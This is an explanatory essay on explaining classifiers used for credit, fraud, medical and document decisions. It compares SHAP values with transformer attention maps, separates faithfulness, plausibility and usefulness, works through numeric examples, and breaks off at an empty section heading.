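# SHAP values, attention maps and human judgement in regulated classification

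## Classifiers, explanations and three ways to judge them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A model trained on past cases turns the input into a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of one class, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A lender's model might put an applicant's probability of default at 0.31. If the lender refuses everyone above 0.20, the applicant gets no loan. The lender chooses the threshold, and a lender with a threshold of 0.35 would have approved the same applicant.

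Banks, hospitals and public bodies use classifiers for decisions they may have to defend to a customer, a patient or a supervisor. Credit classifiers estimate who will repay. Fraud classifiers pick out payments or insurance claims for an investigator, medical imaging classifiers mark scans that may show disease, and document classifiers sort complaints, contracts or clinical notes by their content. Each input to a classifier, such as an income figure, a word or a patch of an image, is called a *feature*.

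Many of these models are too large for anyone to follow by eye. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting models made up 32% of reported uses, more than any other type. These models typically add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, came next with 10%. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explanation, and 64% used SHAP. (Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reported that a fourth survey was due in 2026.) A SHAP value is a feature's share in a prediction, averaged over all the orders in which one could reveal the features to the model. Transformers also have attention maps, which show the weights the network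 uses to combine words or image patches.

Experts tend to approve of such an explanation when it highlights the factors they would have chosen themselves. The central question here is whether that approval is a reason to trust the classifier.

### One prediction or the whole model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local explanations, which give the reasons for a specific decision such as a rejected loan, from global ones, which describe patterns in the model as a whole. Someone checking a lender for bias needs a global explanation, but a refused applicant needs a local one. A global ranking of factors can mislead her, because income may matter most across all applicants and hardly at all in her case. Regulators are also studying explanations, as in the FCA's research note *Credit where credit is due* (2025), on how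 lenders can explain AI's role in credit decisions.

SHAP values are local *attributions*, meaning they give each feature a number for its share in one prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from explanation in general, which also includes rules, similar past cases and accounts of what would have changed the outcome. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

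SHAP is also a *post-hoc* method, which means it explains a model after training and doesn't change it. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a points-based credit scorecard, where the points that add up to the score also explain it. The 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* says that review papers have universally failed to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs to be verified, and point out that researchers had made this claim about attention before experiments cast doubt on it.

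### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences or if long study and use have earned it trust. They give postal code sorting as an example. Lending models do need explanation, because a bank cannot fully specify what it means by a fair decision, and so cannot use an accuracy figure to confirm that its model makes fair ones. An explanation gives people a way to look for what the specification left out. How useful the explanation is for this depends on which of its qualities they have checked.

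*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation reflects what the model used. *Plausibility* is how closely it matches what people expect or would mark themselves. *Usefulness* is how much it improves the decisions of the people who see it. An explanation can have any one of these without the other two, as a hypothetical refusal shows.

The applicant with the score of 0.31 is a nurse who works nights and would have repaid the loan. The case is invented, so we can specify how the model calculates her score. The model starts every applicant at 0.12. It adds 0.15 because she sent the form at three in the morning, 0.02 for her debts and 0.02 for everything else. Without the night-time term, her score would be 0.16 and she would get the loan. Night applications were associated with default in the bank's old records, but the hour is not a valid reason to refuse anyone. A *shortcut* is a pattern like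 this one, which is predictive in the data but indefensible as a reason.

Now suppose the bank's software prints "V117: +0.15; V023: +0.02", where V117 is the hour of application. The figures are true, so the explanation is faithful. It fails on the other two criteria because the loan officer doesn't know what the codes mean, isn't persuaded and lets the refusal stand.

Suppose instead that it prints "debts high relative to income". The officer would have given the same reason, and confirms the refusal without misgivings. This explanation is plausible, but her debts contributed only 0.02, and the explanation does not improve the officer's decision.

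An explanation that is useful but meets neither of the other standards takes a stranger design. The software prints the application's reference number as the main reason whenever the applicant resembles people the model was wrong about before. The reference number is not an input to the model, and no officer would accept it as a reason. But seeing such an absurd reason prompts the officer to open the file, read the payslips and grant the loan.

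Replacing the code V117 with the words "applied at 3 a.m." makes the explanation useful as well as faithful, though it remains implausible. A bank with a faulty model should want this explanation, but if it chooses its explanation method by asking loan officers which output looks right, it will reject it and keep the one about debts.

Jacovi and Goldberg largely gave the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility its current form. They took the terms from earlier work and objected that researchers kept conflating them. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also reject human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation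 matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the prediction is correct, and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

The usefulness criterion comes from what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, which measures whether an explanation helps people do their real task better, such as doctors making diagnoses. They also want that benefit compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Such a trial measures what matters most to a hospital, but it cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented heatmap that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation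 when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust predictions shown with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighted text had no bearing on any prediction.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A test of faithfulness therefore has to leave people's expectations out. The usual approach is to alter the input and run the classifier again.

The *deletion test* checks an explanation that ranks words by importance by comparing how far a classifier's score drops when the top-ranked words are deleted and when random words are deleted. For example, a classifier might score a letter to a bank at 0.90 for "complaint". If deleting the five top-ranked words lowers the score to 0.40, and deleting five random words from a fresh copy lowers it only to 0.80, the drops are 0.50 and 0.10, so the top-ranked words matter far more to this classifier than words picked by chance. The random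 comparison is needed because a classifier may lose confidence in any text with missing words. If the random deletions had lowered the score to 0.45, the ranking would have been barely better than chance.

The insertion test works in reverse, starting with an empty input and adding words. If the blank letter scores 0.10, adding the five top words raises the score to 0.70, and adding five random words instead raises it only to 0.15, then the top words alone are also nearly enough for the prediction.

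*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests for images under the names deletion and insertion. Both use a *saliency map*, a heatmap of importance over the image. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A small area under the curve is better because it means that the probability fell early. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. The tests leave out human judgement because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road it is on. A correct map would then highlight the road, and would score worse when compared with a box that a person drew around the car.

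For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use two differences, where m(x) is the score on the full text x and r is the set of top-ranked words:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r), or 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 for the letter, where higher is better;
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone), or 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, where lower is better.

They average over deletions of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, so that the result does not depend on one choice of how many to delete, and they run random rankings ten times for comparison. Real differences are much smaller than those in the letter. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random rankings, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.187 for LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Attention was more plausible, however, scoring 0.417 for agreement with the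 words that human annotators had marked, against 0.280 for LIME. This split between deletion and plausibility recurs on five of the seven datasets.

One weakness of these tests is that there is no neutral way to remove part of an image. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may classify an oval region pasted on a plain background as a balloon, while small blurred patches barely lower the score because a good classifier can fill them in from their surroundings. They greyed out pixels for the deletion test and started from a blurred image for the insertion test.

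The two tests can also rank methods differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion favours maps that spread importance widely. The paper argues for deletion because it starts from the real image, while the paper's version of insertion starts from a black image, which is far from anything real. This holds for the first steps of each test, but a heavily deleted image is no more natural than a sparsely filled one. The paper's own method also scores best on deletion.

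Deleting words one at a time can also miss a word that matters. If a letter contains "unacceptable" twice and one occurrence is enough, deleting either one alone changes nothing, even though the word drives the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg say this type of test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. They prefer to judge faithfulness by degree, for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than label an explanation faithful or unfaithful. The field has still not settled on a measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, keeps the same definition and describes validation as an open problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

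### What practitioners want explanations for

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked people who apply explanation methods to language what they use them for. They wrote to 94 specialists and interviewed 15. The paper's table of participants lists ten of the 15 as being from industry, but its limitations section gives the number as nine. The study's counts describe these 15 people and are weak evidence about anyone else.

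Thirteen of the 15 interviewees gave some form of justification among their motives, such as winning users' trust or complying with regulation. One, at an AI consultancy, wanted to "remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". Another had found explanations helpful in insurance and finance for seeing why a model accepted or rejected a claim. Finding faults in the model came up less often. Eight interviewees used SHAP-based methods, seven used LIME and six used methods based on the model's gradients.

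Dhaini and colleagues asked what makes an explanation useful, and the main answers were faithfulness and simplicity. Eleven of the 15 respondents said their current methods did not meet their goals. Many did not know how to evaluate an explanation, and some proposed using datasets in which people mark the correct explanation as ground truth. However, agreement with human marks measures plausibility rather than the faithfulness they asked for. If the goal is to reassure a client, a false explanation that cites the nurse's debts works at least as well as the true one that cites the hour.

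There are three competing positions on how to justify a regulated decision. Supporters of SHAP hold that its values soundly explain a decision because they divide the prediction among the features by explicit rules. Supporters of attention maps hold that the weights show what the model used because the network computes its prediction with them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds that high-stakes decisions need models people can read directly, and that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

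## The case for SHAP

Supporters of SHAP point to cases that simpler methods get wrong, such as the letter with two copies of "unacceptable". Suppose the classifier scores the blank letter at 0.10 for "complaint" and the letter with one or both copies at 0.70. Deleting words one at a time misses both copies, because the score stays at 0.70 when either one is deleted. SHAP instead starts from the blank letter and reveals the words one by one, in every possible order. Whichever copy appears first raises the score by 0.60, and the second adds nothing. Each copy appears first in half of the orders, so its SHAP value, which is its average effect across all orders, is 0.30.

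The averaging rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Other researchers had used it to explain single predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They argued that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, and that only Shapley's numbers have all the properties such a sum should have.

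### One refusal by hand

A *coalition* C is a set of features whose values the model receives, and v(C) is the model's prediction when it receives only those values. Most models need a value for every input, so the software fills in the missing ones with background data, such as values from other applicants. The choice of background data affects the result.

Take an invented applicant with high debt (D), a late payment (L) and a short credit history (S). The model's estimates of default risk, in points, are:

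- 10 with nothing known;
- 20 with D, 30 with L and 10 with S;
- 60 with D and L, 20 with D and S, and 30 with L and S;
- 60 with all three.

The bank refuses the application at a risk score of 60, and an explanation has to account for the 50 points above the starting value of 10. The three features can be added in six orders. In each order, a feature's contribution is the change in risk when it is added.

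| Order | D | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, L, S | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| D, S, L | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| L, D, S | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| L, S, D | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| S, D, L | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| S, L, D | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The SHAP values are therefore 20 for debt, 30 for the late payment and 0 for the short history. They sum to 50, which is 60 minus 10.

Shapley's formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. For feature i among n features, it is

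φ(i) = sum over all coalitions C without i of [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where |C| is the number of features in C. The second bracket is what i adds to the coalition. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. For debt, the shares are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for L and S alone, and 1/3 for L and S together. The sum is 10/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 30/3 = 20.

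Debt alone adds 10 points and the late payment alone adds 20, but together they add 50. The extra 20 points are an interaction, because they appear only when the model has both inputs. SHAP splits them equally, so debt gets 20 points (10 + 10) and the late payment gets 30 (20 + 10).

### Why these numbers and no others

Shapley derived the formula from four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values sum to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with nothing known.
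- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two models.

Only one rule satisfies all four conditions, and the refusal shows why. Subtracting the starting 10 from each of its eight predictions leaves the sum of three simple models. One adds 10 points when D is present, another adds 20 when L is present, and the last adds 20 only when both are present. S has no effect in the last model, so the dummy condition gives it zero. D and L are interchangeable there, so symmetry gives them equal values, and efficiency makes those values 10 each. Additivity then combines the three models to give 20 for D, 30 for L and 0 for S. Sarpong and Commey give the general proof,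 which breaks up any table of coalition predictions in the same way.

Other rules each give up an axiom. The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, gives every coalition the same weight. If three features add 60 points only when all three are present, each feature matters in only one of the four coalitions it could join, so its Banzhaf value is a quarter of 60, or 15. The three values sum to 45, which leaves 15 points unexplained. The Shapley values are 20 each and account for all 60 points.

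Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different set of properties. The most important is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution must not fall. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that an older method for decision trees is not consistent. Their first tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average prediction is 20. The older method follows a patient down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average. The tree splits on fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms the average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and then to 80 at the cough split. Fever therefore gets 20 and cough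 gets 40.

The second tree adds 10 points for any cough and asks about cough first. Cough has a larger effect than in the first tree, yet the older method cuts its credit from 40 to 25. SHAP gives 30 to each symptom in the first tree, and 35 to cough and 30 to fever in the second. This property is useful to a bank that retrains its model every year, because without it a factor could matter more to the new model but appear to matter less.

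### How software computes the values

The number of coalitions grows from 8 with three features to more than a million with 20. Sarpong and Commey describe exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond 20 features, so most software uses a faster method.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works for any model. It samples coalitions, runs the model on each, and fits a formula that starts from the prediction with nothing known and adds one fixed number for every feature present. Those fixed numbers are the estimated SHAP values. The formula must match the model exactly for the empty and the full coalition. Every other coalition has the weight

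(n − 1) / [ (n choose k) × k × (n − k) ]

where k is the number of features in it. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five a weight of 0.0014. Small coalitions show a feature acting almost alone, and large ones show what it adds to almost everything else.

With all coalitions included, this regression returns the exact Shapley values, but the fitted formula does not reproduce the model. For the refused applicant, the formula gives a risk of 30 for debt alone, where the model gives 20, and it is off by 10 points on four of the six partial coalitions. No other three numbers that sum to 50 fit better, because separate shares cannot reproduce an interaction.

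*TreeSHAP* is Lundberg and colleagues' faster method for tree ensembles, which include the gradient boosting models common in UK finance. When a tree splits on a feature outside the coalition, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. In one pass, it tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach each leaf, without listing them. Additivity lets it treat each tree separately and sum the results. Lundberg and colleagues report 0.08 seconds for one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten with 100 features. The values are exact for this way of handling missing features, and a second run gives the same numbers. For a boosted classifier, they usually sum to the log-odds, the scale on which the trees' outputs are added, and not to the probability that a loan officer sees.

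A fraud system that must answer within milliseconds needs a faster method for models that are not trees. *Amortised* estimators do the work in advance by training a second model to output SHAP values directly. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to minimise KernelSHAP's regression error over many inputs at once, so training doesn't require the correct SHAP values. On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per prediction to match the network's accuracy.

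The network's raw outputs need not sum to the score, so FastSHAP spreads the gap equally over the features. Suppose it estimates 18, 27 and 2 for the refused applicant. These sum to 47, which is 3 short of the score, so FastSHAP adds 1 to each and gets 19, 28 and 3. Overall, these are closer to the true values of 20, 30 and 0, and Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases the overall error. But the short history, which had no effect, has gone from 2 points to 3, so an amortised estimate can satisfy efficiency exactly but the dummy axiom only roughly.

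The size of such errors depends on the data and on how absent features are handled. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained amortised estimators on five risk datasets. When the background data were complete records of other cases, the estimator and KernelSHAP agreed on the top feature 80% of the time. Across eight ways of handling absent features, agreement ranged from 53% to 90%. The paper describes this as high fidelity. But lenders use reason codes, short phrases that tell applicants why they were refused credit. At 80% agreement, a lender that based these codes on the estimator's top feature would give one applicant in five a different main reason than KernelSHAP would.

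*Integrated gradients*, a related attribution method for neural networks, sums the model's gradients along a straight path from a neutral input to the actual input. Sarpong and Commey identify it with the Aumann-Shapley value, which extends Shapley's rule from members who each join all at once to quantities that increase gradually.

### SHAP for text

For a text classifier, the features are usually *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. The software hides a token by replacing it with a neutral marker, runs the classifier, and uses the change in score as it would for any other feature. Even a short letter has too many coalitions of tokens to test, so the software tests a sample, which may miss the few words that matter.

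Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much sampling changes KernelSHAP's explanations of a classifier built on BERT, an early transformer. They ran KernelSHAP five times on 500 restaurant reviews, with a different random seed each time. With 200 sampled coalitions per review, two runs shared on average 1.09 of their top five tokens. With 8,000, they shared 3.73, but each review took about two minutes on a data-centre graphics chip. The rankings were less stable for longer texts. An auditor who reran a 200-sample explanation of a complaint letter could easily get a different list of words for the same decision.

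Sampling complete feature orderings gave more consistent values than KernelSHAP but took about three minutes per review. Yang and colleagues used its values to train an amortised model, which took less than 50 milliseconds. The model always returns the same values for the same text, but it can also repeat the same error every time.

Grouping tokens cuts the number of coalitions. The SHAP software library has a method called PartitionExplainer that arranges features in nested groups, divides the credit between the largest groups, and then divides each group's share among its members. The library's documentation calls the results Owen values, and SHAP's *Exact explainer* describes them as Shapley values applied recursively. (A contributor on GitHub argues that the correct name for nested groups is Winter values.)

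Suppose that in the sentence "The reply was not acceptable", the words "The reply was" never change the complaint score. "Not acceptable" raises the score from 0.10 to 0.80, so the phrase gets 0.70. The score is 0.20 with "not" alone and 0.10 with "acceptable" alone. "Not" therefore adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, an average of 0.40, which leaves 0.30 for "acceptable". A reader can see both the phrase's total and each word's share.

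The choice of groups is a further assumption. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demirtürk and colleagues, 2022) uses a grammatical parser to select phrases, so that the groups follow the sentence's structure. Explaining long documents is still slow, even with special methods. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) reports a speed-up from hours to minutes in explaining a large language model's output token by token.

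### Do people divide credit in the same way?

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgement. They assumed that a good explanation should agree with one given by a person who understands the model, and chose models simple enough for anyone to understand. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

In one experiment, 30 people considered a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. They divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. SHAP gives each symptom 1, which is the average of the 5 it adds if it comes first and the 3 it takes away if it comes second. In the other experiment, 52 people read about three men who won $1 for each question that the best scorer among them answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly,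 so they won $5. SHAP gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The first man adds $5 if he comes before the second man and $1 if he comes after him, which averages $3. The second man adds $4 if he comes before the first man and nothing if he comes after him, which averages $2.

The paper reports that participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, which explains a neural network's output by comparing the input with a reference input. But it gives only the most common answer in each experiment, not how many people chose it. When participants can write down any numbers they like, the most common answer may come from a minority.

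Lundberg and colleagues ran a similar test with 34 people and the first fever-and-cough tree. The participants divided the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms. The most common response was an equal split, which matches the SHAP values. Fewer people gave fever the larger share, and fewer still gave cough the larger share, as the older tree method does.

The sickness score and the tree both treat fever and cough identically, so anyone who splits credit evenly between equals will agree with SHAP. Only the story about the three men could distinguish Shapley's rule from other sensible rules, such as giving all the money to the winner or dividing it in proportion to correct answers. The only evidence that people prefer Shapley's rule in particular is therefore the responses of 52 readers to that story.

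A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the first paper, objected that its two cases were picked to favour SHAP. The counterexample was a part of an image network that outputs zero unless it finds a certain pattern. When the pattern is missing, a person might give every pixel zero credit, but SHAP may give positive values to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative values to the others. SHAP treats the first fever-and-cough tree the same way. A patient with fever and no cough has a risk of 0, and SHAP explains the drop from the average of 20 as +10 for the fever and −30 for the missing cough. Many people would object to the +10, although it follows from the axioms. The reviewer still supported the paper and later wrote that the authors had addressed the concerns.

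Unlike a loan officer, the participants in these experiments knew the whole model. Their agreement with SHAP supports it as a way of dividing credit among inputs when the model is known. It isn't evidence that a particular lending model relies on sound factors, because SHAP applies the same rule to a model that relies on a shortcut.

Lundberg and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to measuring faithfulness. They trained 50 trees to rate the sentiment of airline tweets. Then, for each of 2,928 new tweets, they took the feature that each method ranked as most negative and replaced its value with the value from a random tweet. Replacing the features SHAP chose raised the sentiment scores most. But three of the four competing methods could pick only one word for the entire dataset, so the only serious comparison was with the older tree method.

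### What supporters claim for regulated decisions

Supporters of SHAP rely most on uniqueness, meaning that only one way of dividing the points among the features satisfies all the axioms. If the refused applicant's lawyer proposes assigning 25 points each to debt and the late payment, the bank can ask which axiom the lawyer would give up. This defence works only when both sides accept the eight coalition predictions because, as Sarpong and Commey note, the theorem does not specify how to calculate them.

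SHAP's supporters also claim that it can explain any model. KernelSHAP needs only a model's outputs, so a bank can explain a classifier whose vendor keeps the code secret, and it can keep the same form of explanation when it replaces a scorecard with boosted trees. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which a statistician could calculate by hand. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call Shapley values the de facto standard for tabular data. Banks promote them too. BBVA AI Factory's *Shapley and Owen values for model output explainability* calls them a robust framework and says the insight they give should foster trust.

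The last claim is that the contributions add up to the score. LIME doesn't guarantee this, so it can leave part of a refusal unexplained. Because SHAP values are in the units of the score, analysts can also compare them across people. Lundberg and colleagues did this for a mortality model trained on the health records of 9,932 people followed for up to 20 years. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk of death more for younger people than for older ones, which a single importance figure for blood pressure would not have shown.

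None of these calculations uses an expert's opinion, and this is the best answer SHAP's supporters have to the case of the nurse who applied for a loan at three in the morning. The model that scored her application adds a fixed amount for each feature, with no interactions. If an absent feature adds nothing, SHAP returns exactly those amounts and ranks the hour of her application above her debts, even if the result looks odd to the loan officer.

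## The case for attention maps

KernelSHAP must run a classifier hundreds or thousands of times on altered inputs to explain one prediction. An attention map needs only one run on the real input, because it displays numbers that a transformer computes while making its prediction. Supporters see this as the great advantage of attention maps over SHAP, but how much it matters depends on what those numbers do inside the model.

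### How self-attention works

A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector, a list of numbers. Vision transformers cut an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. Each layer then updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. *Self-attention* is the step that sets how much each of the other tokens contributes.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of self-attention it uses. A layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with every token's key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It divides each sum by √d, where d is the length of a key, because long vectors would otherwise produce extreme results.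 The *softmax* function then turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. These are the attention weights, and the output for the token is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. For all tokens at once, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token.

A letter might read "Reply unacceptable". Text classifiers such as BERT add a *classification token* at the front, which corresponds to no word, and compute the final score from its vector alone. A word can therefore affect the score only if information about it reaches the classification token. Suppose comparing this token's query with the three keys gives 0 for the token itself, 0.69 for "Reply" and 1.95 for "unacceptable". Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to each of these powers, which gives roughly 1, 2 and 7, and divides each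 result by their total of 10. The attention weights are therefore 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3, the output is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.3, of which "unacceptable" contributes 2.1.

A real layer does this several times in parallel, in units called *heads*, each with its own learned tables. It then adds the combined result to each token's old vector, which is called a residual connection, and passes the new vector through a small network. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and stacked six layers. They noticed that different heads had learned different tasks, some related to grammar, and suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit.

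### From weights to a map

A common vision transformer has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one image produces 144 tables of attention weights. But an attention map needs a single number for each word or patch.

The simplest way to make an attention map is to average the classification token's last-layer weights over the heads. The map is the same for every class, so a scan classifier that scores five lung diseases would give one map for all five. Attention weights are also never negative, so the map cannot show that a polite phrase counted against the class "complaint".

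Another difficulty is that tokens have exchanged information many times before the last layer, so the vector in the position of "Reply" may by then hold mostly information about "unacceptable". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed *attention rollout* to trace the weights back to the original words. If A is a layer's table of weights, averaged over heads, the residual connection makes the layer's effect roughly A + I, where I gives each token a weight of 1 on itself. Rollout halves this sum so that each row adds up to 1 again, then multiplies the resulting tables, (A + I)/2, across all layers.

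Suppose the classifier for the two-word letter has two layers with these attention weights:

| Token being updated | Classification token | "Reply" | "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token, layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "Reply", layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "unacceptable", layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Classification token, layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The last-layer map gives "Reply" 0.6 and "unacceptable" 0.2. For rollout, the bottom row becomes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after adding I and halving. Information about "unacceptable" can reach the classification token by three routes:

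- through the classification token's own vector, 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21;
- through the position of "Reply", 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12;
- through its own position, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

These add up to 0.42. The same sum for "Reply" is 0.23, so rollout reverses the order of the two words.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the maps. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage almost vanished on a larger language model that rates sentiment, where the correlations with the model's gradients were 0.09 and 0.13. They advise caution because rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. Rollout also produces the same map for every class.

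*Gradient-weighted attention* makes the map depend on the class. The gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the score changes as that weight increases slightly. The method multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and then proceeds as in rollout. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.9 therefore counts for more (0.18) than a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.1 (0.06). Later medical studies use the version from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021).

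*Relevance propagation* works backwards from the prediction. It assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen class and divides this among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's output is the sum of contributions of 3 and 1, those inputs receive 0.75 and 0.25 of its relevance. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adapted this rule to transformers. In an attention layer, the weights and the values are both computed from the input, so the simple rule can change the total relevance. The adapted method rescales the shares to keep the total constant. It then multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient and combines the layers as rollout does. The resulting map is specific to the chosen class, whereas older forms of relevance propagation gave nearly the same map for every class.

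The usual comparator for images is *Grad-CAM*, a method designed for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers before transformers. The network's last layers produce a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, weights the grid by that average, sums the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. The resulting heatmap is specific to a class but blurred, because it has to be enlarged from a coarse grid to the size of the image. Recent chest X-ray papers still rely on Grad-CAM, including *PulmoX-Net*, which warns that its heatmaps give only a rough location.

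Chefer and colleagues ran a deletion test of these methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their method did best, with the lowest area under the accuracy curve: 17.0, against 20.1 for rollout, 24.0 for last-layer attention and 34.1 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM may have been at a disadvantage because they had to adapt it to a network it was not made for.

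### What supporters claim

The main claim for attention maps is that attention weights are part of the model's computation. The model used the weight of 0.7 on "unacceptable" when it scored the letter, whereas a SHAP value summarises how the model responds to altered versions of the letter.

This is true, but the output depends on the values as much as on the weights. If the value for "unacceptable" were 0 instead of 3, the word would add nothing to the classification token, even though its weight would still be 0.7. Chefer and colleagues call reducing a head to its weights "myopic" because it leaves out the values and every other part of the network. Jain and Wallace began a long dispute in 2019 over whether the weights nevertheless reflect what drives a prediction. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) take up a modest reply from that dispute, that attention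 can serve as *an* explanation even if it is not *the* explanation.

Supporters also point out that attention maps take little computation. *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) describes attention as available "at no cost" within the model. Ayyar and colleagues measured 0.011 seconds per image for rollout, 0.032 for Grad-CAM and 0.182 for the relevance propagation method of Chefer and colleagues. Gradient-weighted maps do need some extra computation, because the backward pass that produces the gradients takes roughly twice as long as the prediction itself.

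The saving requires access to the model's internals, which a bank does not have if its vendor keeps the code secret. It also does not apply to gradient boosting models, because they have no attention weights.

The last claim is that non-specialists can read the maps. They can understand a shaded word or a bright area on a scan without learning about coalitions or background data. Ayyar and colleagues treat plausibility as just as important as faithfulness, arguing that an explanation that is not strictly faithful may still give users valuable insights. A bank should be wary of that standard, because the false explanation based on the nurse's debts would easily meet its plausibility requirement.

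### Film reviews with highlighted words

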